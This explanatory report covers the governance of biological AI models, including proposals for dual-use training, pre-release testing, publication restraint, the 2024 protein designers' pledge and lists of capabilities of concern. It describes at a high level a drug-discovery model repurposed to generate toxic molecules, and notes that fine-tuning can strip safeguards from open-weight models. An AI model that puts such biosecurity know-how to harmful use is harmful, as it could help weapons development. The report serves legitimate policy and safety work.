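# Dual-use training, pre-release evaluation and publication restraint for developers of biological AI

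## What are developers of biological AI asked to do, and why?

Biological AI models are machine-learning systems trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA sequences, protein sequences and the three-dimensional structures of molecules. They predict how biological molecules behave or propose new ones, and researchers use them in vaccine development, cancer therapy and drug discovery. The same abilities could help someone build a biological weapon. Biosecurity specialists have therefore asked developers to take three voluntary precautions: learn to judge how others could misuse their work, test each model for dangerous abilities before anyone else gets it, and hold back both the model and its preprint until the tests are finished. A preprint is a paper that authors post publicly, on sites such as bioRxiv, before peer review.

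*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 possible measures against misuse. Under voluntary commitments, it suggests that leading developers evaluate their models before release and publish neither preprints nor models until the evaluations are complete. The paper's seven most promising measures include evaluation but not voluntary commitments. Dual-use training is not among the 25. That request comes from laboratory biology, where funders already expect scientists to recognise dangerous work in their own proposals. Protein designers launched their own pledge in March 2024.

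### Biological models and general-purpose models

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report on biosecurity, sorts biological models by breadth. Biological foundation models learn from large collections of sequences and can be adapted to many tasks. Evo 2, for instance, was trained on nine trillion nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and can make predictions and designs for DNA, RNA and proteins. Biological design tools are narrower. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, for example, predicts molecular structures. Other writers use "biological design tool" for both kinds.

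A general-purpose model is a large language model, such as Claude or GPT, that learns mostly from text and can discuss many subjects, including biology. It can summarise the literature, explain a laboratory method or suggest why an experiment failed. The usual worry is that such models make novices more capable. In an undated essay, *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, John Halstead of the Centre for the Governance of AI argued that some biological models could instead advance the scientific frontier and make deadlier attacks possible. He thought novices were unlikely to get far with these tools, which demanded both scientific knowledge and programming skill.

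The division between general-purpose models and biological tools is weakening. Halstead expected general-purpose models to learn to operate biological tools on a user's behalf, and some now do design work themselves. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target) that Claude designed autonomously and researchers validated in the laboratory.

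The two kinds of model also reach users differently. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, defines a model's weights as the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour. Anyone who has the weights and the code to run them can use the model on a private computer or fine-tune it, which means training it further on data they choose. Some developers publish the weights for download, which is called an open-weight release. Others keep the weights on a server and let people send requests to it, as Anthropic does with Claude. Most leading biological models are open-weight, while many leading general-purpose models are not.

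Safety testing is also uneven. Most companies at the frontier of general-purpose AI now run their own biosecurity evaluations, according to *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on how such models refuse dangerous requests. But researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford and other universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, as Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*.

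### Dual use

Biologists call knowledge or technology dual-use when people could use it for either benefit or deliberate harm. Nearly all of biology is dual-use to some degree, so governments have tried to define a narrower area that needs oversight. For years, the United States used the category "dual-use research of concern" (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results someone could readily misuse to cause serious harm. Moulange and colleagues thought the DURC policy's list of worrying experiments could be a template for defining worrying models, though they noted that the policy was already in dispute.

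DURC is no longer the current American category. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. Government, 2026). ASPR (2026), the preparedness office of the US health department, confirmed in a notice of the same title that it replaces the 2024 policy on DURC. The new policy bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful in one of seven listed ways and could have serious consequences for society. Before applying for funds, a lead scientist must decide whether a project fits that description and attest to the answer in writing. Scientists can only do that after learning what to look for, and the case for training AI developers is that the same is true of them.

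### The concern and the sceptics' answer

Moulange and colleagues described two ways biological models could add to the danger. Better prediction reduces the time, money and expertise a laboratory needs to test and revise its designs, which helps vaccine makers but would also help weapons programmes. Models that can design might also let someone create new agents that are more harmful than known ones or that existing checks would fail to recognise. In 2023 they knew of no recorded attempt to use such a tool to do harm. They expected the first risk to come from well-resourced actors, such as state weapons programmes or people inside existing research facilities.

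Chan and colleagues describe a series of separate steps, from predicting a structure, through designing a working protein and generating a whole genome, to producing a viable organism and finally a hazardous one. Researchers using Evo and Evo 2 have produced viable organisms. They generated complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these genomes worked in the laboratory. A later analysis, also cited by Chan and colleagues, found that the viable phage genomes were close to known sequences. No published study has taken a novel human pathogen from AI design to experimental validation.

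Many developers of these models think the concern is misplaced. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, records the argument they made at a workshop in January 2025. Several protein designers said that a computer design becomes a hazard only when someone makes the molecule. Even then, most candidates perform poorly, and finding one that works takes extensive physical screening. On this view, the sensible checkpoint is the company that synthesises DNA to order.

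Rivera accepted these facts but doubted that they would last, arguing that as models improve, a larger share of designs will work and the screening burden will shrink. Rivera also argued that it is better to spot a threat on the computer than after someone has built it. Some evidence already shows high success rates on easy problems. Chan and colleagues cite one family of models whose antimicrobial peptides showed activity in 97 percent of cases. But a peptide is a short molecule with a single job, while a pandemic agent would need to replicate, spread, cause disease and get past the immune system all at once. The sceptics' point about failed designs is therefore strongest for pandemics, the outcome that matters most.

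They can also point to the difficulty of laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 participants in which access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to virology. A 2026 study found that novices with such models were 4.16 times as accurate on purely computational tasks as those with only the internet. Both studies tested general-purpose models on beginners, so they provide little evidence about how much a specialised biological model would help a competent team, the case that worried Moulange and colleagues.

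The disagreement is therefore largely about the near future and which models deserve attention. Halstead thought that most biological tools carry limited risk. Rivera judged that current tools did not justify restrictions on access, in part because nobody had settled which capabilities should trigger them. Under that uncertainty, testing before release is easier to justify than restricting access, because it is one way to find out whether a particular model is among the dangerous minority.

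### Why the requests go to developers, and why they are voluntary

The July 2026 U.S. biosecurity policy barely restricts model building. Its prohibitions don't cover purely computational research, even when scientists develop models or use them to design novel forms of biological agents, unless the work involves an "entity of concern", a category for certain foreign countries, institutions and individuals. The policy applies when a proposal includes plans to physically create or modify a dangerous agent. For AI itself, the U.S. Government promises an interagency group to monitor developments. In Europe, Halstead found soon after the AI Act passed that biological tools fell under neither its high-risk applications nor its general-purpose models, although a system that combined a language model with such a tool might count.

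Governments tried to identify risky models by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report to the government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological. This approach makes some sense for language models, because more compute has generally meant more capability, and only a few companies can afford large amounts of it. The link between compute and capability is much weaker for biological models.

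| Model | What it does | Training compute (operations) | Against the 10²³ threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | Predicts molecular structures | 1.38 × 10²³ | Just above | Rivera |
| RoseTTAFold | Predicts protein structures | At most 3.7 × 10²⁰ | About 270 times below | Moulange and colleagues |
| RFdiffusion | Designs new proteins | 2.14 × 10²⁰ | About 470 times below | Rivera |

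RFdiffusion can invent proteins that do not exist in nature. Rivera regarded this as potentially more hazardous than predicting structures, as AlphaFold 3 does, yet the order would have covered AlphaFold 3 and not RFdiffusion. Lowering the threshold would not help much, because one low enough to cover every capable model would also cover a great many harmless ones. On ProteinGym, a set of public tests for models that predict the effects of mutations, a lightweight model with only a few parameters ranked tenth of 72, ahead of some much larger protein language models.

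Training a biological AI model can cost relatively little. Moulange and colleagues estimated that training RoseTTAFold took eight graphics processors (GPUs) four weeks, which would cost about $10,000 at Google Cloud's September 2023 price of roughly $1,267 a month per processor. They compared this with a reported $63 million for GPT-4. The RoseTTAFold figure is old, covers only chip rental and describes a modest model by today's standards, so a system on the scale of Evo 2 would cost far more. Still, it shows why a regulator cannot find developers of biological AI by watching for large purchases of computing power.

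Developers of biological AI are also hard to coordinate. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Many come from university laboratories and start-ups. By contrast, when the White House sought voluntary commitments on general-purpose AI in 2023, it began with seven companies. Many governments would need to adopt a rule for biological models, and developers could move to a country that had not. Voluntary requests remain an option when regulation is this difficult, but Halstead pointed out that the same dispersion weakens self-regulation, since a large and varied set of groups would all have to follow the same norms without compulsion.

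These requests also conflict with the field's habits. Academic scientists publish code and weights so that others can check their results, adapt a model to a new problem and build on it. In a survey that Chan and colleagues cite, 82.5 percent of 57 leading tools had at least one open-source component. Open release is also cheaper, because an academic group can post a file for almost nothing, while few grants cover the servers and staff needed to run a hosted service. Google DeepMind, which has the servers and staff, initially restricted access to AlphaFold 3. Scientists protested in an open letter, and Sherwood-Randall and colleagues note that the company released the code and weights within six months.

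### Why the test has to come first

A developer who hosts a model can act on a bad test result at any time by blocking certain requests, limiting who may use the model or shutting it down. A developer who publishes the weights gives up these options, because other people will have made copies that the developer can't recall or monitor. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call such distribution "effectively irreversible". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), which deals with open-weight frontier models in general, concludes that this irreversibility makes every precaution before release matter more.

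Safeguards inside the model do not remove the problem. In models that anyone can alter, fine-tuning can often cheaply undo protections added after the main training run, and users can often remove safety filters altogether, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). Testing a model after release still has some value, because the results can be used to warn DNA suppliers what to look out for or to persuade the developer to build the next model differently. However, it cannot keep the tested model from anyone who has already downloaded it.

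The same request covers the preprint because these models are cheap to train. A detailed paper on a very large language model is of limited use to a reader without tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing, but a competent group with the data and a full account of the method may be able to build its own version of a small biological model. Researchers have done this for legitimate reasons, as with OpenFold, an open-source re-creation of AlphaFold 2. If a developer withholds the weights but publishes the complete method, such a group is delayed only by roughly the time it takes to follow the method.

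## What do the proposals and pledges say?

Moulange and colleagues suggest in the fourth of their 25 measures that developers might, for example, voluntarily commit to finishing evaluations before publishing and to monitoring a model after release.

Their sixth measure, on publication norms, is similar to measure 4 but sets a different standard. Developers would explain why they think a release is safe, leave certain details out of papers and preprints, and withhold the weights until an assessment has found them safe enough to share. Measure 4 only requires the developer to finish the evaluation. A developer who completed the tests, found a dangerous capability and published anyway would have kept the promise in measure 4 but broken the norm in measure 6. Measure 6 would, however, allow an early preprint if it omitted the hazardous details. Under this measure, journals and conferences could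 also refuse work from authors who ignored the norm.

Publication norms, like voluntary commitments, are missing from the seven measures that Moulange and colleagues thought most promising. They chose those seven for feasibility and likely effect on risk:

- evaluations for dangerous capabilities;
- channels for reporting vulnerabilities;
- structured access, which usually means running a model on a server for authenticated users;
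- identity checks on customers;
- screening of DNA orders;
- securing laboratory equipment;
- shared infrastructure for hosting models.

Measures 4 and 6 are among six aimed at the development of risky models, and none of the six is among the seven on the list. Moulange and colleagues thought other stages were better targets because it is hard to tell a harmful model from a permissible one. Some of the seven still depend on restraint, since structured access and customer checks work only while the weights stay private. The ranking is therefore a stronger argument against relying on promises than against withholding weights. Moulange and colleagues described all their proposals as theoretical and in need of testing.

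### From the Seattle summit to the pledge

Protein designers were already planning their own voluntary guidelines. On 25 October 2023 the Institute for Protein Design, a University of Washington centre directed by David Baker, held a summit in Seattle for academics, companies, funders and government officials. In *Results from our summit on responsible AI* (2023), the institute promised to join a community effort to write the guidelines. It gave one example of a possible rule, an obligation to report worrying research practices. The announcement did not mention delaying publication.

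The summit's participants regarded DNA manufacture as a key control point. In *Protein design meets biosecurity*, Baker and the Harvard geneticist George Church (2024) proposed that suppliers screen and log every genetic sequence they make. Screening could miss a protein designed from scratch, because it may resemble nothing on a list of known threats, but a log would let investigators trace it later. But Baker and Church also wanted funders, publishers and policymakers to discourage scientists from using biosecurity "as an excuse to not share new methods and advances".

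Both men signed the resulting pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* (2024), which protein designers launched on 8 March 2024 at a conference in Boston. More than 90 researchers had signed by that day, according to Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024). Rosetta Commons, a consortium of laboratories that develop protein-design software, soon reported 154 signatories from 28 countries in *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools*. The pledge's own list had 186 signatories on 24 April 2025, so most of the growth came early.

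The counts are not quite comparable because Rosetta Commons included the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the former White House official Raj Panjabi, whom the pledge lists separately from the signatories as "supporters". The signatories, who include two researchers at Google DeepMind and several at Chinese universities, signed as individuals. UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* states that a signature did not imply an institution's endorsement, so Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, did not commit Microsoft by signing.

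### What the signatories promised

The ten commitments, in shortened form, are to:

1. pursue research that benefits society and avoid work likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse;
2. help prepare for and respond to outbreaks and other emergencies;
3. buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders;
4. help to improve that screening;
5. continuously evaluate their protein-design software, and seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks;
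6. help to improve the methods of evaluation;
7. review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings;
8. report concerning research practices;
9. communicate the benefits and risks of their research;
10. revise the commitments as needed and share them with newcomers.

The third commitment is the easiest to verify, because a laboratory's purchase records would show whether it had complied. The fifth is the one that bears on releasing models, but it has no deadline. An accompanying list of ways to carry it out includes testing before release, resolving meaningful risks first, and limiting the release of systems whose risks nobody can resolve. The drafters added that such lists were not exhaustive and that each signatory should act "in ways that are appropriate for them". A signatory could therefore test a model only after publishing it and still claim to have honoured the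 fifth commitment.

That would be hard to reconcile with the guiding principles that come before the commitments, in which the signatories accept a duty to assess and mitigate risks before they share software widely. They also agree that developers should limit access to systems with "identified meaningful and unresolved risks". This rule applies only once somebody has identified a risk, judged it meaningful and failed to resolve it. An untested model has no identified risks, so the rule gives no reason to hold it back. Under measure 4 of Moulange and colleagues' menu, developers would wait because the model had not been tested.

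The pledge does not mention preprints or require signatories to delay them. The closest passage says that a risk assessment should consider whether releasing a model, its weights, its training data or its methods would add to existing risks. Since a preprint usually discloses methods, a cautious signatory might decide to finish the assessment before posting one. However, the same passage expresses the belief that the benefits of sharing methods openly "strongly outweigh potential risks", and warns against using security as an unjustified excuse to limit open science. The ninth commitment suggests that signatories disclose the risks of software they publish, which adds a section to the paper but does not delay it.

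Training also gets little attention. The tenth commitment suggests discussing the guidelines with students and trainees, but nobody has to take the kind of course that Urbina and colleagues, who work on drug discovery, called for in 2022.

Nobody has the job of checking whether signatories keep their commitments, and the pledge sets no penalty for breaking them. The eighth commitment deals with reportable conduct, but its examples are an intention to cause harm and a failure to obey the law, neither of which covers skipping an evaluation.

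### The case for a legal duty

In *AI and biosecurity* (August 2024), Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues called the pledge a crucial first step but judged voluntary commitments "necessary but insufficient". Two of them, Anita Cicero and Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, had signed the pledge as supporters, and three others had worked on the original Evo model. The paper describes the signatories as committed to evaluating models before release, which is firmer than the wording of the fifth commitment.

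Bloomfield and colleagues gave three reasons why voluntary assessment would fall short. Academics are under pressure to publish quickly, so anyone who accepts a delay is at a disadvantage. Developers often lack expertise in biosecurity, a gap that training might narrow. The field also has no standard way to evaluate a model's risks. Regulators would face this last problem too, so Bloomfield and colleagues wanted government bodies to design and validate the tests. They compared the situation with research on human subjects and the handling of live Ebola virus, where society does not rely on scientists' ethical promises alone.

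Their alternative was a law allowing a US federal agency to put a narrow class of models through an independent evaluation before release and to impose safety measures if necessary. The law would cover private companies as well as scientists with federal grants. A model would qualify in either of two ways:

- Its developer used very large amounts of both biological data and computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations.
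- Its developer used less computing power but had especially sensitive data that few people can obtain, such as new data linking viruses' genomes to their capacity for pandemic spread.

The first test would cover very few models, since even AlphaFold 3 used roughly 700 times less computing power than that example. The proposal would therefore depend mostly on the second test, which would require somebody to decide which data count as sensitive.

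Evaluators would ask whether a model could plausibly make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent or better able to evade immunity and medical countermeasures. Making such a pathogen to test this would be dangerous, so they could use harmless stand-ins. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted officials to set thresholds in advance and to start from a presumption of openness.

They thought the United States was a promising place to begin. Of 59 publications describing biological models, 58 percent had at least one US-based author, as did 18 of the 20 models that used the most computing power. But those figures cover the field only up to early 2024, and the later count of tools across 76 countries suggests that one country's law would leave out many developers.

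Experts from China, the United States and other countries have since given governments similar advice. INHR/CNAS's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* came from a dialogue hosted by INHR, a Geneva-based organisation, and the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. Tianjin University's biosafety centre and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security both endorsed the recommendations, which cover training, evaluation and release. For example, investors could make biosecurity training a condition of funding for AI start-ups, and governments could limit open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. Governments should also consider mandates where competition prevents companies from adopting good practice voluntarily. Much of the advice is to "consider" or "explore" a measure, so a government could accept it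 without imposing any duty on developers.

| Text | Who is bound | What triggers the duty | What counts as a completed evaluation | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulange and colleagues, measure 4 | Leading developers who volunteer | A planned preprint or release of weights | Not defined | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Moulange and colleagues, measure 6 | Developers who adopt the norm | Publication or release of weights | A finding that the weights are safe enough to release | Journals and conferences could | Possible refusal of the paper |
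| *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments* | Individual signatories, not their employers | Work on protein-design software; release is a suggested deadline | Not defined, though relevant experts should be involved | Nobody named | Nothing specified |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Public and private developers of a narrow class of models | Planned release of a model that meets the computing or data test | Independent tests with thresholds set in advance | A federal agency | Penalties not specified; the agency could restrict a risky model |
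| INHR/CNAS | Developers of highly capable models, if governments act | For governments to decide, with a focus on capability thresholds | Standards that governments and experts would develop | Governments would run or oversee testing | Nothing specified |

### The protein designers' reply

Many protein designers doubted that anyone knew enough to write such rules. Members of the Rosetta Commons consortium responded in December 2024, when the US AI Safety Institute asked for comments on chemical and biological models. In *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*, Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) argued that there was little empirical evidence of actual risks from computational research, and that any restriction should be proportionate to demonstrated risks. They wrote as individuals, with the endorsement of the consortium's director, Jeffrey Gray.

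They also explained why evaluating these models is difficult. Developers of chatbots can test whether a model refuses harmful requests, because the wording often reveals the user's intention. A protein model receives a sequence or atomic coordinates, which do not reveal intention, and a structure predictor that withheld some structures would not serve its purpose. A single test also could not cover every tool, because the tools do different things. RFdiffusion, for example, generates the backbone of a new protein, while ProteinMPNN proposes sequences that might fold into a given backbone. Curtis and colleagues knew of no common method for assessing risk and no developer who had decided in advance which result would require action.

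Without an agreed test, developers who promise to wait until evaluations are complete must each decide what "complete" means. A careful group could wait for months while a careless one published after a single check. The lack of a test does not show that the models are safe, however, and Curtis and colleagues concluded that establishing robust evaluations should be a top priority. They wanted tests aimed at the few models most likely to confer dangerous characteristics, and they suggested that researchers commit to an evaluation plan before starting, much as some scientists preregister a study. They were close to Bloomfield and colleagues on these points but differed more over authority. Curtis and colleagues asked government for toolkits, expert advice and funding incentives, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues wanted an agency that could hold up a release.

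The designers preferred DNA synthesis as the checkpoint. LeCun took the same view when backing the pledge, and DailyAI quoted a post in which he recommended controls on synthesis machines and not on AI research. Yet Curtis and colleagues acknowledged that better design tools would make existing screening less reliable, because it works largely by comparing orders with known threats. They asked for public money to develop new screening methods, but thought that universal adoption of screening and a system for tracking orders might be even more urgent.

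Bloomfield and colleagues had already answered the argument that screening DNA synthesis orders makes model evaluation unnecessary. In August 2024 no country legally required suppliers to screen, and a new US directive applied only to recipients of federal funds. Even under a universal rule, skilled groups could still obtain DNA without placing a screened order. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore supported both mandatory screening and model review. While these gaps remain, screening is a weak reason to skip evaluating the few models that might help someone evade it.

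The designers also distrusted some of those who had cited security as a reason to limit access. Google DeepMind withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a model that predicts the effects of mutations, citing potentially unsafe uses. Some researchers doubted that this was the only reason, and the company's later change of course on AlphaFold 3 made them more suspicious. In a survey by Curtis and colleagues, opinions varied widely on whether safety or security ever justified limiting access to protein-design tools. Most respondents did not find the justifications offered so far credible. Only about 54 people answered, roughly three-quarters of them during one European conference, so the result is weak evidence about the whole field. Still, a voluntary norm depends on people like these, who are less likely to accept a delay if they suspect a commercial motive.

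Curtis and colleagues also raised the practical objection that if a small academic group could neither run a hosted service nor publish the weights, people outside the group might have no way to use the model.

### From implementation to calls for law

In January 2025 about 40 people met in Washington for a workshop that, according to Rosetta Commons (2025), aimed to help implement the pledge. *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) grouped the recommended actions under three aims: DNA screening that can handle AI-designed sequences, assessment of the risks and benefits of design capabilities, and regular forums for scientists and policy specialists. These correspond most closely to the fourth, sixth and seventh commitments. Publication delay was not among the three aims.

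By 2026 some of the pledge's backers wanted binding rules, starting with DNA suppliers. Baker and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter for mandatory screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* noted that many of the largest suppliers already screen and keep records voluntarily. The signatories wanted US law to require both. Such a law would give legal force to the checkpoint that Baker and Church had recommended two years earlier, without placing a new duty on model developers.

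In October, Panjabi (2026), one of the pledge's listed supporters, went further in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*. Leading AI companies had just signed a voluntary accord at the White House that left them largely free to decide what their safeguards should be and when a risk was serious enough to act on. Panjabi wanted independent evaluators to test AI models before deployment, and tracing tools for biological design systems so that investigators could follow a worrying sequence if someone ordered it.

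Panjabi also wanted governments and companies to agree in advance on triggers, meaning specific observations that would each set off a specific response. The idea came from experience with bird flu. In 2023, after the virus infected a father and daughter in Cambodia, the national security adviser asked Panjabi whether to alert the president. Panjabi's team had already agreed that sustained human-to-human transmission would signal an emergency, and surveillance data showed no unusual rise in cases, so Panjabi advised waiting. One trigger Panjabi proposed for AI is evidence that someone without advanced training had used it to solve experimental problems that once needed an expert. This trigger suits a general-purpose model better than a protein-design tool. The equivalent for a biological AI model would be a test result, chosen before testing, that determined whether the developer could publish.

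## What would dual-use training teach an AI developer?

A developer can only choose a trigger before testing if they know which results would be worrying, and even experienced developers may never have considered this. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company, uses machine learning to search for new drugs. Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute that holds conferences on chemical and biological weapons risks, invited the company to explain how someone could misuse such software. The company's researchers had spent decades trying to improve human health, and some of their projects dealt with Ebola and neurotoxins. Yet they had never thought about misuse, as Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two co-authors wrote in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2022.

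To prepare the talk, the team took a model that normally avoided toxic molecules and redirected it to favour them. *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a later presentation by Ekins, reports that in less than six hours the model generated 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

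Nobody made any of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, Urbina and Ekins wondered whether they had already crossed an ethical line by running the program, and decided not to narrow the results. They left details out of the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers then cut more.

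The experiment involved toxic molecules, which cannot spread from person to person as a virus can, so it is poor evidence about pandemics. It is also one company's account of itself. It is still useful to the argument about training because capable people, working close to dangerous subjects, had not thought about misuse until somebody asked them to.

### The training that Urbina and colleagues wanted

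Urbina and colleagues explained why they had overlooked the potential for misuse: "We are not trained to consider it". King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) summarises their recommendation that universities strengthen ethical training for students in science and other disciplines, especially computing, so that they learn about misuse early in their careers. Urbina and colleagues also wanted discussion at major conferences, statements of broader impact in funding applications and a hotline for reporting suspicious work.

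*Researchers Warn AI for Drug Discovery Could Make Biochemical Weapons* (Hendrix, 2022) describes a proposed code of conduct for people already in industry. Companies that adopted it would train their employees, secure their technology and prevent misuse. Ekins's presentation lists training for company scientists separately from training for computing students. It also recommends weighing a project's benefits and risks before it starts, and considering whether anyone should do the work at all.

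The model for the code was the Hague Ethical Guidelines, which experts from 24 countries drew up in 2015 with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Under awareness, OPCW's *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025) states that teachers, chemists and policymakers should know the multiple uses of chemicals, including their use as weapons. OPCW's *Hague Ethical Guidelines Brochure* (2025) describes the guidelines as a foundation that each sector can adapt. A code for biological AI could borrow the awareness principle, but somebody would still have to decide what developers need to learn, and later work on biological models supplies much of that content.

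### Who might misuse a model

Developers tend to picture users like themselves. A course would ask them to consider who else could obtain the model, such as an insider at a research facility or, in an example from Urbina and colleagues, a hostile state.

The need for programming skill, which Halstead expected to hold novices back, is becoming less of a barrier. Teran's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) observed that by spring 2026, coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, had opened computational biology to a much wider group of researchers. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, adds that agents may increasingly coordinate several biological tools across a whole project. It describes this as a possible route to misuse and does not report a case of it. Still, a developer can no longer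 assume that a difficult installation will keep beginners from misusing a model.

How a teacher introduces dual use may affect whether developers listen. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that people sometimes use "dual use" as an accusation of recklessness, which shuts down discussion. Many protein designers already distrust security arguments, and they would probably stop listening to a course that treated them as suspects. Developers can accept that others might misuse their model without admitting they did anything wrong.

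### Which capabilities matter

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues drew up a list for biological models in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025). They took the experimental outcomes that worried US policymakers and worked out what an AI model would have to do to help bring each one about. A model has a capability of concern if it could materially help someone to:

- make a pathogen spread more easily;
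- make a pathogen cause worse disease, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
- make a toxin more poisonous, or design a new one;
- make a pathogen or toxin more stable in the environment or easier to disperse;
- change which species or tissues a pathogen can infect;
- hide a pathogen or toxin from diagnostic tests or DNA screening;
- make it resist drugs or preventive treatments;
- help it evade existing immunity;
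- make a particular population more susceptible to it;
- recreate or acquire an eradicated pathogen or one with pandemic potential.

Pannu and colleagues would test first for the abilities most likely to contribute to a pandemic: increasing a pathogen's spread, severity or immune evasion in humans, and recreating or acquiring a pandemic pathogen. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread can still kill many people, but the harm is self-limiting. When the paper appeared, only one of its examples, generating viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and validated.

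The list names abilities rather than organisms. Pannu and colleagues accept that lists of dangerous pathogens are useful for controlling physical samples, but think they give AI developers false reassurance. A developer who had memorised a pathogen list might see no problem with a general model of how viruses change hosts, because the model did not concern any listed virus. Developers also need to know that the list of abilities applies to datasets. Several entries in the full version cover laboratory methods that measure a dangerous trait at scale, because other people could train models on the results.

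Pannu and colleagues worked from the 2024 policy, which the White House has since replaced, so a course would need to distinguish these capabilities from the current legal definitions. The capabilities remain a reasonable guide to risk.

### What a model adds, and how its release changes the risk

In *A different shade of grey*, Chris von Csefalvay (2022) objected to the alarm over Urbina's experiment, arguing that the world already had plenty of chemical warfare agents and calling the prospect of AI inventing more an "unreasonable spectre". The objection is useful for training because a model that can do something dangerous adds little risk if anyone could already do it just as easily without the model. Pannu and colleagues likewise advise developers to consider what a model contributes beyond existing technologies such as search engines.

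Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, propose a closer comparison for biological models, in which developers ask whether the new model could plausibly exceed openly available ones at a capability of concern. Nobody can measure this before training, so developers should assume the project will meet its goals. They should be more cautious if they have sensitive data that nobody else can obtain, because other groups could not easily build an equivalent. A weakness of the comparison is that a series of models could each pass by improving only slightly on the last, even if the total improvement was large.

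The release plan matters as much as the model's abilities. Hanke and colleagues would give a project a higher risk score if it planned to publish more of its components, such as weights, training code and data, and a lower score if it planned safeguards or restricted access to vetted users. Keeping the weights private offers less protection if the code and sensitive training data are public, because an AI agent could help someone retrain the model.

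Some precautions are possible only early in a project. A group has to decide before training which data to leave out, and it can budget for a hosted service only if it knows it may need one. Hanke and colleagues also suggest agreeing at this stage on what would trigger further precautions. For example, a group could promise to offer only managed access if its model made accurate predictions about viruses that were absent from the training data.

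### When to call in an expert

Hanke and colleagues would start a formal review if developers either can reasonably expect a model to have a capability of concern or plan to train it on data at Biosecurity Data Level 1 or above. This proposed scale runs from 0 to 4 and ranks datasets by how far they could enable dangerous abilities.

The first condition is easier to apply to the many biological models that have a single purpose, which their developers know from the start. EVEScape, for instance, was designed to predict viral mutations that evade immunity. Broad foundation models are harder to judge because their uses may become clear only later. The data condition requires less guesswork, although experts still need to define the levels in more detail.

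In a university, the lead scientist would flag the project and an institutional board would help review it. Hanke and colleagues expect only a small fraction of biological models to need a review. They acknowledge that a lead scientist might keep quiet to avoid extra work or protect future funding. Training can help a scientist recognise a project that needs review, but it doesn't remove these incentives to keep quiet.

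### Self-assessment tools

Laboratory scientists already have a short questionnaire for checking whether their research has dual-use potential. The Netherlands Biosecurity Office created the Dual-Use Quickscan, a free website with 15 questions that researchers answer with "yes", "no" or "unknown". To build it, Vennis, Schaap and colleagues searched the literature for existing frameworks, extracted questions and grouped them by theme (*Dual-Use Quickscan*, 2021). Biosecurity experts then wrote the final questions and added explanations and examples from published work.

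The first question is whether the work involves a high-risk pathogen. The next ten mostly concern changes to a biological agent's properties, including its host range, virulence, stability, spread, drug resistance and effect on diagnostic tests. These ten overlap heavily with the list from Pannu and colleagues. Question 12 is about whether others could use the resulting knowledge or technology maliciously. The last three cover possible harm to the environment, the economy and society.

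A "yes" to any question suggests dual-use potential, and each additional "yes" makes it more likely. An "unknown" may become clearer as the work proceeds. Researchers who answer "yes" or "unknown" to any question should talk to a biorisk adviser, such as their institution's biological safety officer. If every answer is "no", dual-use potential is unlikely but still possible. Vennis and colleagues recommend repeating the exercise when applying for a grant, after an important change or unexpected result, and before publication. The site stores answers only on the user's computer, so researchers can be candid.

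A committee of researchers and safety specialists from universities, industry and government reviewed the draft questionnaire for content, clarity and ease of use. Vennis and colleagues do not report a trial in which ordinary researchers used the questionnaire and experts checked their answers. The committee's review supports the choice of questions, but it does not show how often a researcher using it would miss a risky project.

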